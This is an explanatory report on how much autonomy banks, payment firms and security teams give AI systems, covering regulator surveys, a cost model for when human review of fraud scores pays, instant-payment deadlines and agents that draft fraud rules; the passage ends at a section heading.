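# Why banks, fraud teams and cybersecurity teams give AI systems more autonomy, and how far the incentives go

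## What these systems do and how much they decide alone

Banks, payment companies and security teams use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions that staff would otherwise handle, such as whether to let a card payment through, which warnings of money laundering to examine more closely, and whether to disconnect a laptop from the company network. A system's autonomy is how much it may decide and do without a person approving it first. Firms set the degree of autonomy for each task. A bank may let one model refuse card payments all night without an employee reviewing any of them, but require a clerk to read another system's emails before they are sent to customers.

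Firms have reasons to give AI systems more autonomy. Software is faster and cheaper than staff, criminals can act before staff respond, and a firm that has automated a task can undercut one that hasn't. The damage from mistakes discourages this, as do the law, insurers, and regulators who worry about many banks making the same mistake at once. How much the systems already decide is harder to establish than the headlines from recent surveys suggest, partly because "AI" covers several quite different things.

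### Five kinds of system

Fraud scoring is the most familiar of these systems. A customer taps her card in a city she has never visited, for five times what she usually spends. Before the terminal shows a result, a model compares the payment with her history and produces a fraud score, an estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the bank, the payment fails. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) classes this as classical machine learning: developers train a model on past transactions with known outcomes, adjusting its internal parameters until it reliably reproduces those outcomes.

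Banks also use software that monitors customer accounts and raises an alert when a pattern looks like money laundering, such as a small café depositing far more cash than a café its size could plausibly earn. Someone then has to do alert triage, which means deciding whether to close, investigate or act on each alert. An AI system can gather the café's records, find that the owner has just taken over the shop next door, and propose closing the alert.

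Back-office agents handle administration that customers rarely see. When a customer writes to change their address, for example, the agent reads the letter, checks the attached document, updates the record and drafts a confirmation.

Security teams use the other two kinds. In attack detection and containment, software might notice that a payroll clerk's account has logged in at three in the morning from a country where the firm has no office, and has begun copying files. It then contains the attack, or stops it from spreading, for instance by disabling the account or isolating the clerk's computer. Vulnerability finding and patching happens before anyone has broken in. For example, a system reads the code behind a bank's website, finds a form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the customer database, and writes a patch, which is code that fixes the flaw.

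### Narrow models and AI agents

A fraud model only produces a score, and the bank decides in advance what each score triggers. The model cannot phone the customer, open another file or try a different approach. Mills (2026) lists fraud detection among the long-established uses of rules-based systems and task-specific models in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Mills says many of these systems and models do one well-defined job and behave predictably once in service. Because the job is so narrow, card issuers have for decades let such models decline payments without human involvement.

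An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps and uses tools to carry out a task. A language model by itself only returns text, but an agent also has a goal and access to other programs, such as a customer database, an email account or a payment system. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the agent breaks its goal into smaller tasks, picks a tool for each, checks the results and revises its approach. For example, if a customer's proof of address is illegible, the agent might search the customer's file for an older document or ask for a new one, even though nobody scripted either step.

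That freedom makes agents useful for work that no programmer could lay out in advance, but it also makes them hard to test. A bank can run last year's payments through a fraud model and count the mistakes, because it now knows which were fraudulent, but it has no such record of every path an agent might take through its systems.

The card-fraud model is highly autonomous but does one narrow task, while agents can do a broad range of tasks and, for now, mostly work under supervision. Banks' long use of card-fraud models is weak evidence that they will soon trust agents with payments, but it does show that they don't object in principle to software declining a customer's payment on its own.

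Mills complains that people use the word "agentic" loosely and increasingly apply it to older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. Anyone who asks firms whether they "use agents" will therefore get some answers about systems that do no planning.

### Five roles for the human

Mills measures autonomy by what the person still has to do, on a scale that draws on work by Feng and colleagues. At the low end, the person is an operator, who does the work and uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise a product's terms. A collaborator plans and acts with the system, for example to refine a comparison of savings accounts. A consultant gives guidance while the system leads, for example by stating preferences as it builds a plan for switching accounts. An approver authorises the key steps of something the system has prepared, such as a transfer. An observer watches the results while the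 system acts continuously within limits that people set beforehand.

The top two roles, which matter most in banking and security, correspond to two working arrangements. Under human approval, the system prepares an action and a person must authorise it. Under human monitoring, the system acts within limits while a person watches and can stop or undo its actions.

The middle of the scale is unclear because Mills describes the human "consultant" in two ways that give the AI different amounts of autonomy. In one passage, the AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the human decides. In another, the system carries out tasks and seeks guidance when necessary. The second reading fits the name better, since the system consults the human, but it also means that a consultant may approve fewer actions than an "approver" does, because the system does not ask about everything. The approver's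 role is also unclear, since the person signs off key steps and somebody has to decide which steps are key.

The five kinds of system can be placed only roughly on this scale. Fraud scoring is at the observer end for most payments, because the bank sets the threshold, the model applies it to each payment, and staff monitor losses and complaints. Banks can instead send payments with scores in an uncertain middle range to an analyst, so people may have two different roles in the same system. Alert triage is nearer the middle. An investigator who must confirm each proposed closure is an approver. If the bank lets the system close the most obviously harmless alerts and checks a sample afterwards, the investigator is an observer for those alerts.

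Back-office agents can sit anywhere on the scale, though firms keep most of them at the low end. In containment, the level of autonomy depends on how much damage a wrong action would do. A security team might let software isolate one laptop at night but still insist on approving the shutdown of a payments server. In vulnerability work, software can look for flaws with a person as observer, because searching a copy of the code changes nothing in the live system. Installing a patch calls for an approver, because a bad patch can take a banking service down.

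Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous, and does not present the scale as a forecast. The scale's main weakness for comparing systems is that it has only one dimension. A card-fraud model and an agent free to act across a customer's finances would both have a human observer, so the scale would not distinguish them. A comparison also has to consider breadth, meaning how many possible actions each system is choosing from.

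### What UK financial firms report

The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth joint AI survey with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies replied, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of the 196, 86% use AI. Of the 105, 80% have deployed AI agents and another 14% plan to within a year. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy, meaning agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

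Two per cent of 105 is two firms.

About 80% of these firms use agents for decision support, 46% have agents that can execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% have agents with "conditional autonomy", where a person must approve certain actions. The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can use several kinds of agent at once. An agent that executes actions within predefined rules acts without case-by-case approval unless the rules require it. The rules may be tight and the actions trivial, such as moving a file or closing a ticket. Still, nearly half of these firms have given agents some permission to act, which is not apparent from the 2% figure alone.

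Few firms let AI agents move money or settle a customer's case. Productivity and coding agents are the most common types. Automated customer communication is rarer, at 16% of firms, or 34% with planned deployments included. According to DIGIT, at most 9% of firms use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or plan to in the coming year. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that most agents make recommendations, while people make the decisions and carry them out. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by the *Financial Times*.

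On security, the survey is more about firms' plans. Lewis Silkin notes that many firms expect to deploy AI-driven tools for security operations, identifying vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, and that their managers are paying more attention to patching.

The firms reported these figures themselves. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, so the rise in AI use from 75% to 86% is not a clean trend. It also warns that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. The 105 firms that finished the long questionnaire may be keener on AI than the 91 that did not, which would make the 80% share with agents too high for the full group. In the extreme case that none of the 91 had an agent, the share across all 196 firms would be 43%.

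Counting firms also gives a small broker the same weight as a high-street bank. According to Lewis Silkin, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material. The 2% would matter much more if the two firms with broadly autonomous agents were among those ten than if they were start-ups.

An approval step does not guarantee that anybody exercises judgement. Mills points out that oversight weakens when reviewers have too many cases, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. A bank whose clerk clicks "approve" four hundred times a day would still be truthful in reporting human approval. Firms also have a limited basis for putting more people in the observer's role. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full respondents have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around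 half told the regulators that they monitor their systems continuously.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) drew responses from 118 firms and measured automation by use case, meaning a single application of AI inside a firm. Some 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning they could make a range of decisions alone but needed human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, that is about 13% of all use cases. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2%.

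This 2% and the 2% of 2026 don't show that nothing changed, because the earlier figure is a share of applications of every kind, while the later one is a share of firms and covers only agents. Most of the earlier applications were narrow models. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run, made up only 17% of use cases in 2024, while gradient boosting, a technique that combines many small decision trees and is common in fraud scoring, made up 32%. Large banks also dominate a count of use cases. The median number of use cases was 39 at large UK banks and 49 at large international banks, compared with 9 across all firms.

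Counting use cases or agents doesn't show how many decisions software makes. A model that screens every card payment at a big bank counts as one use case, and so does a tool that three lawyers use to summarise contracts. The card model should not appear at all in the 2026 agent figures. A bank can therefore truthfully say it has no agents handling payments while its fraud model blocks thousands of payments a day.

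### Why other surveys give other figures

Three more surveys from 2026 found lower adoption of agents than the UK regulators did, and one of them seems to have found far more autonomy. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms around the world between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% were adopting agentic AI. Of all the firms surveyed, 29% were running pilots and 23% had gone further. Adoption was 57% among fintechs, which are young, technology-led financial companies, and 45% among traditional institutions.

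The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gathered 340 survey responses between January and March 2026. In its report *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), published in June, 62% of respondents said their organisation used AI agents. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported from the survey that 93% of the firms with agents grant them some autonomy. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August and found that 30% used agentic AI and 25% were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, a local news report.

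| Survey | Who answered | Share with agents | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, via DIGIT | 105 UK firms | 80% | Deployed agents, including coding and productivity tools |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 340 professionals worldwide | 62% | Agents in use, including simple bots |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 352 firms worldwide | 52% | Pilots (29%) and later stages (23%) |
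| Hong Kong regulator, via HK01 | 20 groups and 78 affiliates | 30% | Agents in use; a further 25% had pilots |

Differing definitions probably explain much of the spread. Cambridge's glossary uses "agentic" only for multi-step systems that carry out complex workflows without continuous human intervention. The Cloud Security Alliance defined agents broadly and says its 62% includes simple task-oriented bots. In the UK, the most common agents were coding and productivity tools, which firms can buy off the shelf and give to staff quickly.

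The samples differ as much. Of Cambridge's firms, 37% have fewer than about fifty employees and 58% are in emerging or developing economies. Its larger firms had taken up agents more often than its small ones (57% against 47%), and Cambridge acknowledges that firms already interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed people rather than firms, so a large bank could count several times. It recruited them through its own membership, partners and events, and a few work for cloud providers or regulators. Eleven per cent did not know whether their employer used agents. Anjuna, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents, so it gains if agents look widespread and insufficiently controlled. None of this makes the answers false, but the Alliance itself asks readers to treat them as directional. Dates may matter too, since Cambridge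 finished collecting its data in January and firms were adding agents quickly.

The 93% figure covers respondents whose organisations use agents and give them any autonomy, however limited. Of all respondents whose organisations use agents, 7% chose no autonomy, with humans making all decisions. Another 55% chose limited autonomy, where the AI performs tasks under active human oversight; 33% chose conditional autonomy, where it acts alone in low-risk situations; and 5% chose high autonomy, where it operates independently even for critical actions. More than half of the 93% therefore comes from firms that still keep a person closely involved.

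"93% grant autonomy" and "2% grant broad autonomy" can describe much the same industry, because the two surveys' results are similar when both are measured as shares of all respondents. The Alliance's 5% applies only to the 62% of respondents with agents, so it is about 3% of all respondents, against 2% in the UK. Conditional autonomy comes to about 20%, against 22% in the UK. The match is partly luck, since the Alliance's categories add up to 100% while UK firms could report several kinds of agent, and the surveys word their definitions of "conditional" differently.

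The figures for trading still differ when both are measured against all respondents. Of the Alliance's agent users, 20% have agents in trading and investment management, or about 12% of all its respondents, while at most 9% of the UK firms use or plan to use agents to execute trades. The Alliance's category explicitly includes algorithmic trading, in which programs followed fixed rules to buy and sell long before language models existed. The Alliance also counts fraud detection and money-laundering monitoring (41% of agent users) as work for agents. Some of those systems will be agents in the full sense, which read case files and choose their next step, but others are surely old scoring models relabelled as agents.

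## When it pays to take the human out of a decision

A bank whose software refuses some card payments outright and sends others to an analyst has weighed the costs of review. The analyst's time costs money and the customer has to wait, so review is worthwhile only where the analyst's judgement saves enough to outweigh both. The bank can work out which payments meet that test from six numbers.

Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, based on the bank's fraud score. The bank loses L if a fraudulent payment goes through and F if it blocks a good one, including the lost fee and the chance that the customer leaves. A human review costs c. During the review, a fraudulent payment causes a loss of d, which is zero if the bank can hold the money, and making a good customer wait costs w.

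| Action | Average cost per payment |
|---|---|
| Allow | pL |
| Block | (1 − p)F |
| Human review | c + pd + (1 − p)w |

The last row optimistically assumes that the reviewer is always right. The bank should pick whichever action costs least. This is the basic rule of cost-sensitive classification, the branch of machine learning that weighs each error by its cost (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). Under this rule, a bank can be right to refuse a payment that is probably legitimate.

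### The threshold and the review band

Suppose first that the bank has no reviewers. Allowing and blocking a payment have the same expected cost when pL = (1 − p)F, which gives a threshold of p = F/(F + L). If, for illustration, a missed fraud costs L = £500 and a wrong block costs F = £20, the threshold is 20/520, or 3.8%. The bank blocks a payment with a 5% chance of fraud, even though 19 out of 20 such payments are good, because a missed fraud costs 25 times as much as a wrong block.

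The threshold for refusing a payment falls as the payment gets larger. In Elkan's example, refusing a good card payment costs the bank $20, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because doing so may prevent further fraud. Approving a good payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment only if the chance of fraud is above 34%, but it should refuse a $5,000 payment if the chance is above 2.3%.

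Reviewers add a third option, here with c = £5, w = £3 and d = 0. For a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, allowing costs £50 on average, blocking costs £18 and review costs £7.70. Review is cheaper than allowing when p is above (c + w)/(L − d + w), which is 1.6%, and cheaper than blocking when p is below (F − c − w)/(F − w + d), which is 70.6%. The fraud scores between these two thresholds form the review band. Cases inside the band go to a person, and the software decides the rest alone.

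A band doesn't always exist. Review has its best chance at the threshold, where allowing and blocking are equally expensive (£19.23 each in the example). If it isn't cheaper there, it isn't cheaper anywhere. Putting p = F/(F + L) into the cost of review and rearranging gives the condition for a band:

c(F + L) < FL − Fd − Lw

In the example the left side is 2,600 and the right side is 8,500, so the band exists with room to spare.

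*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces the idea to a rule that Chow published in 1970, long before AI agents. Under that rule, if both kinds of error cost the same and handing a case over costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should hand over every case with a probability between 20% and 80%. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives the limits of that range when the two kinds of error have different costs, and its formulas match the two above when rewritten in the notation used here.

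*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a working band at a large, unnamed online merchant. In autumn 2019 the merchant scored payments from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approved those under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those above 617 (3.2%). Fraud analysts reviewed the remaining 15% or so, plus some payments that special rules picked out. An analyst could also pass a puzzling case to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer. That usually gave the right answer but cost far more, so the merchant in effect had a second, narrower band inside the first.

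The merchant's costs also show how much L and F have to include. When a fraud got through, the merchant lost the goods and paid a surcharge to the card processor. It also risked penalties for a high fraud rate and more attacks from criminals who had noticed its lax checks. When it blocked a good customer, it might lose the sale if she didn't pay another way, and perhaps lose her future business too.

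All of these are the firm's costs, not society's. If the law let a bank leave £400 of the £500 loss with the victim, the bank's L would be £100, and it would allow payments with up to a 7.8% chance of fraud without checking them, instead of 1.6%, even though the fraud would do just as much harm. F is incomplete in the same way, because the harm to a customer who can't pay for her train home costs the bank nothing unless she complains or leaves.

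The same variables apply to other tasks. In containment, p is the chance that an attacker controls a laptop, L is the damage if the attack continues, and F is the cost of cutting off an employee whose laptop was not compromised.

### Three ways to lose the human

Changing one number at a time is enough to remove the reviewer from the example.

| Change | Threshold | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 1.6% to 70.6% |
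| The bank can't hold the payment (d = £500) | 3.8% | None |
| Review is expensive (c = £20) | 3.8% | None |
| A wrong block is cheap to undo (F = £6) | 1.2% | None |

If the money leaves before the analyst looks, she can only confirm the loss, so review costs as much as allowing the payment, plus her time. The band in which review is worthwhile disappears well before the loss is total, once the bank loses £295 of the £500 during the review. Payment deadlines can therefore rule out human approval however good the analysts are. Recovering money afterwards seldom makes up for the loss. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator of Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, reports that the central bank's recovery process returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims in 2025.

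Expensive review has the same effect. In the example, the bank should stop using people once a review costs more than about £16. An analyst's wages alone may never make a review that expensive, but when staff are short, the cost also includes any losses from other cases the analyst doesn't have time to review.

In the F = £6 case, the bank blocks more payments rather than fewer. Suppose a customer can release a blocked payment by tapping a button in her banking app. A wrong block is then a minor nuisance that costs less than the £8 needed to review a good payment, so the software may as well block any payment with more than a 1.2% chance of fraud and let customers correct the mistakes. Blocking has become a reversible action, meaning that the bank or customer can undo it quickly and cheaply if it proves wrong.

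The software does not become more accurate in any of these cases. A firm can have good reasons to give a system more autonomy without believing the system has improved.

### Adding an AI reviewer

So far the only alternative to a quick automatic decision has been a person. An AI agent can now do some of the analyst's work, such as reading the customer's history and comparing the delivery address with earlier orders. Suppose the AI costs £0.20 per case and adds no delay, but passes 5% of frauds and blocks 5% of good payments. Its average cost is 0.20 + 0.05pL + 0.05(1 − p)F, which comes to 1.20 + 24p. A human who makes no errors costs 8 − 3p, so the AI is cheaper when p is below about 25%.

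| Chance of fraud | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Allow |
| 0.25% to 25% | AI reviewer |
| 25% to 71% | Human reviewer |
| Above 71% | Block |

The human still reviews a wider range of scores than the AI reviewer, but probably fewer payments, because fraud is rare and most payments have low scores. The AI reviewer also checks payments with a 0.25% to 1.6% chance of fraud, which previously went through unchecked because human review was too expensive. But about five in six of the payments it blocks at a 1% chance of fraud are legitimate.

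*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a similar sequence. A small language model answers first, a larger one takes over if the small one is probably wrong, and a human expert gets the case only if the system is still too uncertain.

The human's range depends heavily on the AI's error rate. It shrinks to between 59% and 71% when the error rate is 2% instead of 5%, and disappears below about 1.6%. But those last few points of accuracy may be the most expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate a system to pay for, and finds that going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. Firms therefore often do best by automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people, even once the technology matures.

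Their estimates come from computer vision, where single firms could profitably automate about 11% of the labour cost of the tasks exposed to it. They expect the pattern to hold for language models, but that's an extrapolation. They also find that the profitable share rises sharply when many firms share the cost of developing one system. A small bank might therefore rent an AI reviewer with a 1.6% error rate even if it couldn't justify building its own.

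### Measuring the band in an experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested when human judgment improves on an AI's. They asked 1,501 people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them the probability that each was true as estimated by GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the model was confident, they did worse than if they had copied its answer. The best policy was to give people the cases where the model's estimate was between 33% and 69% and automate the rest. In a second experiment, this policy got 74.9% of answers right, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who saw the AI's estimate and decided every case.

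An August 2026 revision recalculated the policy for a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The share of cases sent to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the predicted gain over letting the AI decide everything fell from 2.3 percentage points to only 0.4.

These results don't transfer directly to a bank. The experiment weighted both kinds of error equally and ignored the cost of people's time, and its participants were amateurs. The predictions for the newer model also assume that people would respond to it as they did to GPT-4o. Including the cost of people's time would make the human share smaller still, while using expert reviewers with information of their own would raise it.

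*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a person and an AI draw on the same evidence and the person doesn't account for the overlap. An analyst who sees an unusual address, and then a high fraud score that already reflects the address, counts it twice. In the paper's model, if the overlap is large enough, it is always better for either the person or the AI to decide alone than for the AI to assist the person. If AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, automation eventually becomes the best option at every level of overlap. An analyst who phones the customer is much harder to replace than one who rereads the file, because the AI reviewer doesn't have what the customer said on the call.

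### Reviewers who make mistakes

Assuming a perfect human reviewer has favored the human side. If she instead has the AI's error rate of 5% in each direction, her band shrinks from 1.6%–70.6% to 1.9%–26.8%, even when no AI reviewer is available. At the top of the old band, most payments are fraudulent, so a reviewer who passes one fraud in twenty loses more money than she saves by rescuing good customers. If the AI reviewer is also available, she is never the cheapest option, because she makes as many mistakes and costs more. She would be the cheapest option for some payments only if she erred in fewer than about 2.1% of cases.

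It is unclear whether real analysts can do that, and some evidence suggests they would struggle. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was undecided. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues from earlier studies that adding unstructured human review to a stronger system makes its decisions worse while giving false assurance. It recommends that regulators set measurable standards, such as detection rates, rather than just requiring a person to be present.

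Giving reviewers more information may not improve their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested three popular methods of explaining fraud scores with the merchant's professional analysts and found no evidence that the explanations helped. Matching cases to analysts may help more. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) predicted which analyst was likely to get which payment wrong and assigned cases accordingly, within each analyst's capacity. The cost of errors fell by 8.4% on average, but the analysts were simulated, and the work came from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

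Removing a weak reviewer has a drawback that c leaves out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that automating entry-level work destroys the training that produces later experts. A bank may also need its analysts when its automated check fails, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) treats their ability to step in as a reserve that a firm has to maintain through regular activity. A bank that considers only the cost of today's reviews will keep too few people.

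### Scores that are wrong, and criminals who learn them

Every formula above assumes that the fraud score is a true probability. Such a score is called calibrated: about 3% of the payments scored at 3%, for example, turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose the model scores a payment at 1% when the true probability is 3%. The bank allows the payment, at an average cost of £15, when a human review would have cost £7.91.

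Many models rank payments well but get the probabilities wrong. Elkan says naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, usually give estimates too close to 0 or 1, and advises finding the best threshold by experiment. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes the exact probabilities that Chow's rule needs as impossible to know in practice. The merchant's band of 500 to 617 out of 1,000 can mislead if read as a 50% to 62% chance of fraud, since only about 15% of the transactions in the study were fraudulent.

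A bank can correct for this by grouping past payments by score and counting the frauds in each group. But it learns whether payments were fraudulent mainly for those it allowed. Zeimarani and colleagues note that a bank never finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so a model can keep blocking too many good payments without the bank's records showing it.

Criminals create a different problem because they adapt to the scores. If a gang discovers that small payments to long-established accounts score below 1.6%, it will send more of them. The fraud rate just below the threshold then rises, and scores that were well calibrated become too low. The AI reviewer's 5% error rate is an average over ordinary cases, but a criminal who finds one of its mistakes can exploit it repeatedly. A second model may not catch the mistake either because, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*,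 AI systems with similar designs tend to make the same errors.

One defence is to review a random sample of payments that the model would have allowed. If a payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, reviewing it costs the bank about £3 more than letting it through, but the bank learns what fraud the model is missing. Another defence is to tighten the limits after a run of errors. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found that records of recent incidents improved predictions of the next one in two datasets of AI agents at work, which suggests that errors come in clusters. They then model when a person should take over and when the agent should get its autonomy back. The datasets cover coding and other agent tasks, not payments, but a gang exploiting a newly found weakness would produce the same kind of cluster.

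### Rare losses that the average hides

L is an average, so very different businesses can have the same L. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 missed frauds cost £250 and one costs £250,000. L is still about £500. A bank that misses 500 frauds a year will see no £250,000 loss in about 61% of years. After such a year, it will estimate from its own data that L is £250 and set its limits too loosely.

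Even a correct average may mislead a small firm. A large bank can absorb an occasional £250,000 loss, but a small payment company might not survive one, so it should be willing to pay for more reviews than the formula implies. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) includes severity in a more general model, where the total cost of a decision is the cost of automation, plus the cost of oversight, plus the chance of a harmful failure multiplied by its average severity. The best level of automation falls as severity rises. But because this model also uses an average, a firm that has never seen its worst loss will still underestimate severity.

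If the bank can tell in advance which payments could cause the large loss, it can use a different L for them. Review begins at a 3.2% chance of fraud when L is £250 and at about 0.003% when L is £250,000, so in practice a person looks at every payment that could cause the larger loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which people monitor the system in general but approve individual decisions above a set value or for vulnerable customers. The limit has to apply to running totals as well as single payments, because otherwise a thief can take the £250,000 in a thousand payments of £250.

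## Payment checks that must finish in seconds

A card payment must be approved or declined in a fraction of a second and an instant bank transfer in less than ten seconds, so software has to decide both without an analyst. Part of this time pressure is technical, and the rest comes from laws and industry rules. The UK has chosen to give its banks days to decide on transfers they find suspicious.

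### A card payment in a quarter of a second

Suppose a customer buys headphones online with her card. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe how their employer, the payments company Ant International, checks such a payment within 250 milliseconds (ms). The software gathers the details of the purchase, then fetches earlier transactions by the same customer, on the same card and from the same device, which takes 50 to 60 ms. It also looks up a precomputed summary of her links to other customers. Her own history may look ordinary even if her device or network location has links to fraud.

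A model turns all this into a fraud score in 47 ms on average, and within about 80 ms 99% of the time. Another program then applies the company's current rules and its intervention budget, the share of payments the company is willing to interfere with. In a 2026 trial, the budget was 0.5%, or one payment in 200. Unlike a system with a threshold based on costs, a system with a strict budget would still stop only one payment in 200 if fraud doubled overnight, until somebody raised the limit.

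A payment company can respond to a score by approving the payment, asking the customer for more proof (such as a one-time code), holding the payment, or declining it. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a paper with authors from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, uses a five-point scale. The system allows payments at 1, allows and monitors them at 2, adds friction at 3, blocks them or asks for verification at 4, and blocks them at 5. When the system asks for proof, the person it brings into the decision is the customer. This works against a thief with a stolen card number but does little against an authorised payment scam, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, because the victim has the code and will type it in.

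Holding a payment is impractical at a shop till because the customer is waiting for an answer. An online seller can take the payment and delay the parcel, which is probably how the merchant in the previous section gave its analysts time.

Other card systems have similar or tighter limits. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models*, a 2025 review, repeats Visa's claim that its system scores payments in under 100 ms. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026), a proposal rather than a working system, allows less than 10 ms for payments in shops. Both times are too short for a person to check a payment, and the 10 ms limit also excludes some software. By the proposal's figures, boosted decision trees need 0.6 ms, while a model that analyses networks of accounts needs 28.4 ms and has to run overnight.

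### Ten seconds for a bank transfer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, requires money sent by instant transfer in euros to be available in the payee's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour on any day. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send such transfers since 9 October 2025. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must return the money to the payer's account.

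The scheme rules of the European Payments Council (2026), the industry body behind the euro instant-transfer scheme, give the two banks nine seconds in total to process the transfer and make the money available. The banks therefore can't spend the whole ten seconds on fraud checks. *EPC 2025 SEPA Rulebook Updates*, a guide from the banking-software vendor Mambu, explains the intermediate limits.

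| Time since the order | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The payer's bank should have an answer |
| 7 seconds | The clearing system, which passes the transfer between banks, rejects it if no answer has come |
| 9 seconds | Latest time for the payer's bank to learn the outcome |
| 10 seconds | Legal limit for the money to reach the payee |

An analyst could barely open the customer's file in that time, let alone phone her.

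Banks used to check for sanctions by comparing the names on each transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. According to the regulation's preamble, this flagged a very high number of transfers, and the large majority proved innocent once somebody checked them. Nobody could check instant transfers before the deadline, so banks automatically rejected the flagged ones, as the cost model predicts when a bank can't hold a payment.

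The EU responded by moving slow checks outside the ten-second limit. Banks must now check their own customers against the asset-freeze lists at least once a day, instead of screening each instant transfer against them. The regulation also requires a bank to check, before a customer authorises a transfer, whether the payee name she typed matches the account number, and to warn her if it doesn't. The European Payments Council allows up to five seconds for the reply to this check, and prefers one second or less. That time doesn't count towards the ten seconds, because the customer hasn't placed the order yet.

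### Agents that work after the payment

A language model is too slow to check the headphones purchase. In Tan and colleagues' tests of their system, leading models took about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on average to return a single risk level, while decision trees took under 0.1 seconds. An agent that opens files and checks its own results needs to call the model several times. Firms therefore tend to use agents where no payment is waiting.

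*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) presents an agent that starts work once a classifier has scored a payment. The agent can inspect the transaction, the explanation of the score, connected accounts and similar past cases before returning a verdict with written reasons. Even Paul Chang of the cloud vendor AWS says in PYMNTS, a payments news site, that agents can prepare cases but human analysts should keep authority over the decisions.

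Agents can also change how a live system handles payments without checking the payments themselves as they come in. In Tan and colleagues' design, an agent studies the payments that the system got wrong and proposes new rules once a week. A separate program with fixed criteria tests the proposals against known outcomes and admits at most five new blocking rules per week. The rules affect only borderline payments, blocking some at risk level 3 and releasing some at level 4.

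The testing step matters a great deal. When language models instead wrote themselves free-text lessons from past mistakes, they blocked 15% to 41% of payments, compared with 5% to 6% under the full system. *SAGE* (2026) gives an agent the more direct role of rewriting and tuning the fraud classifier's code.

An agent that writes rules doesn't decide payments itself, but a bad rule could block thousands of legitimate payments before anybody notices. The need for speed doesn't justify leaving people out of this work, since an analyst could easily read five rules a week. Yet Tan and colleagues make human review optional in production and ran their experiments without it.

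### Larger models in the live decision

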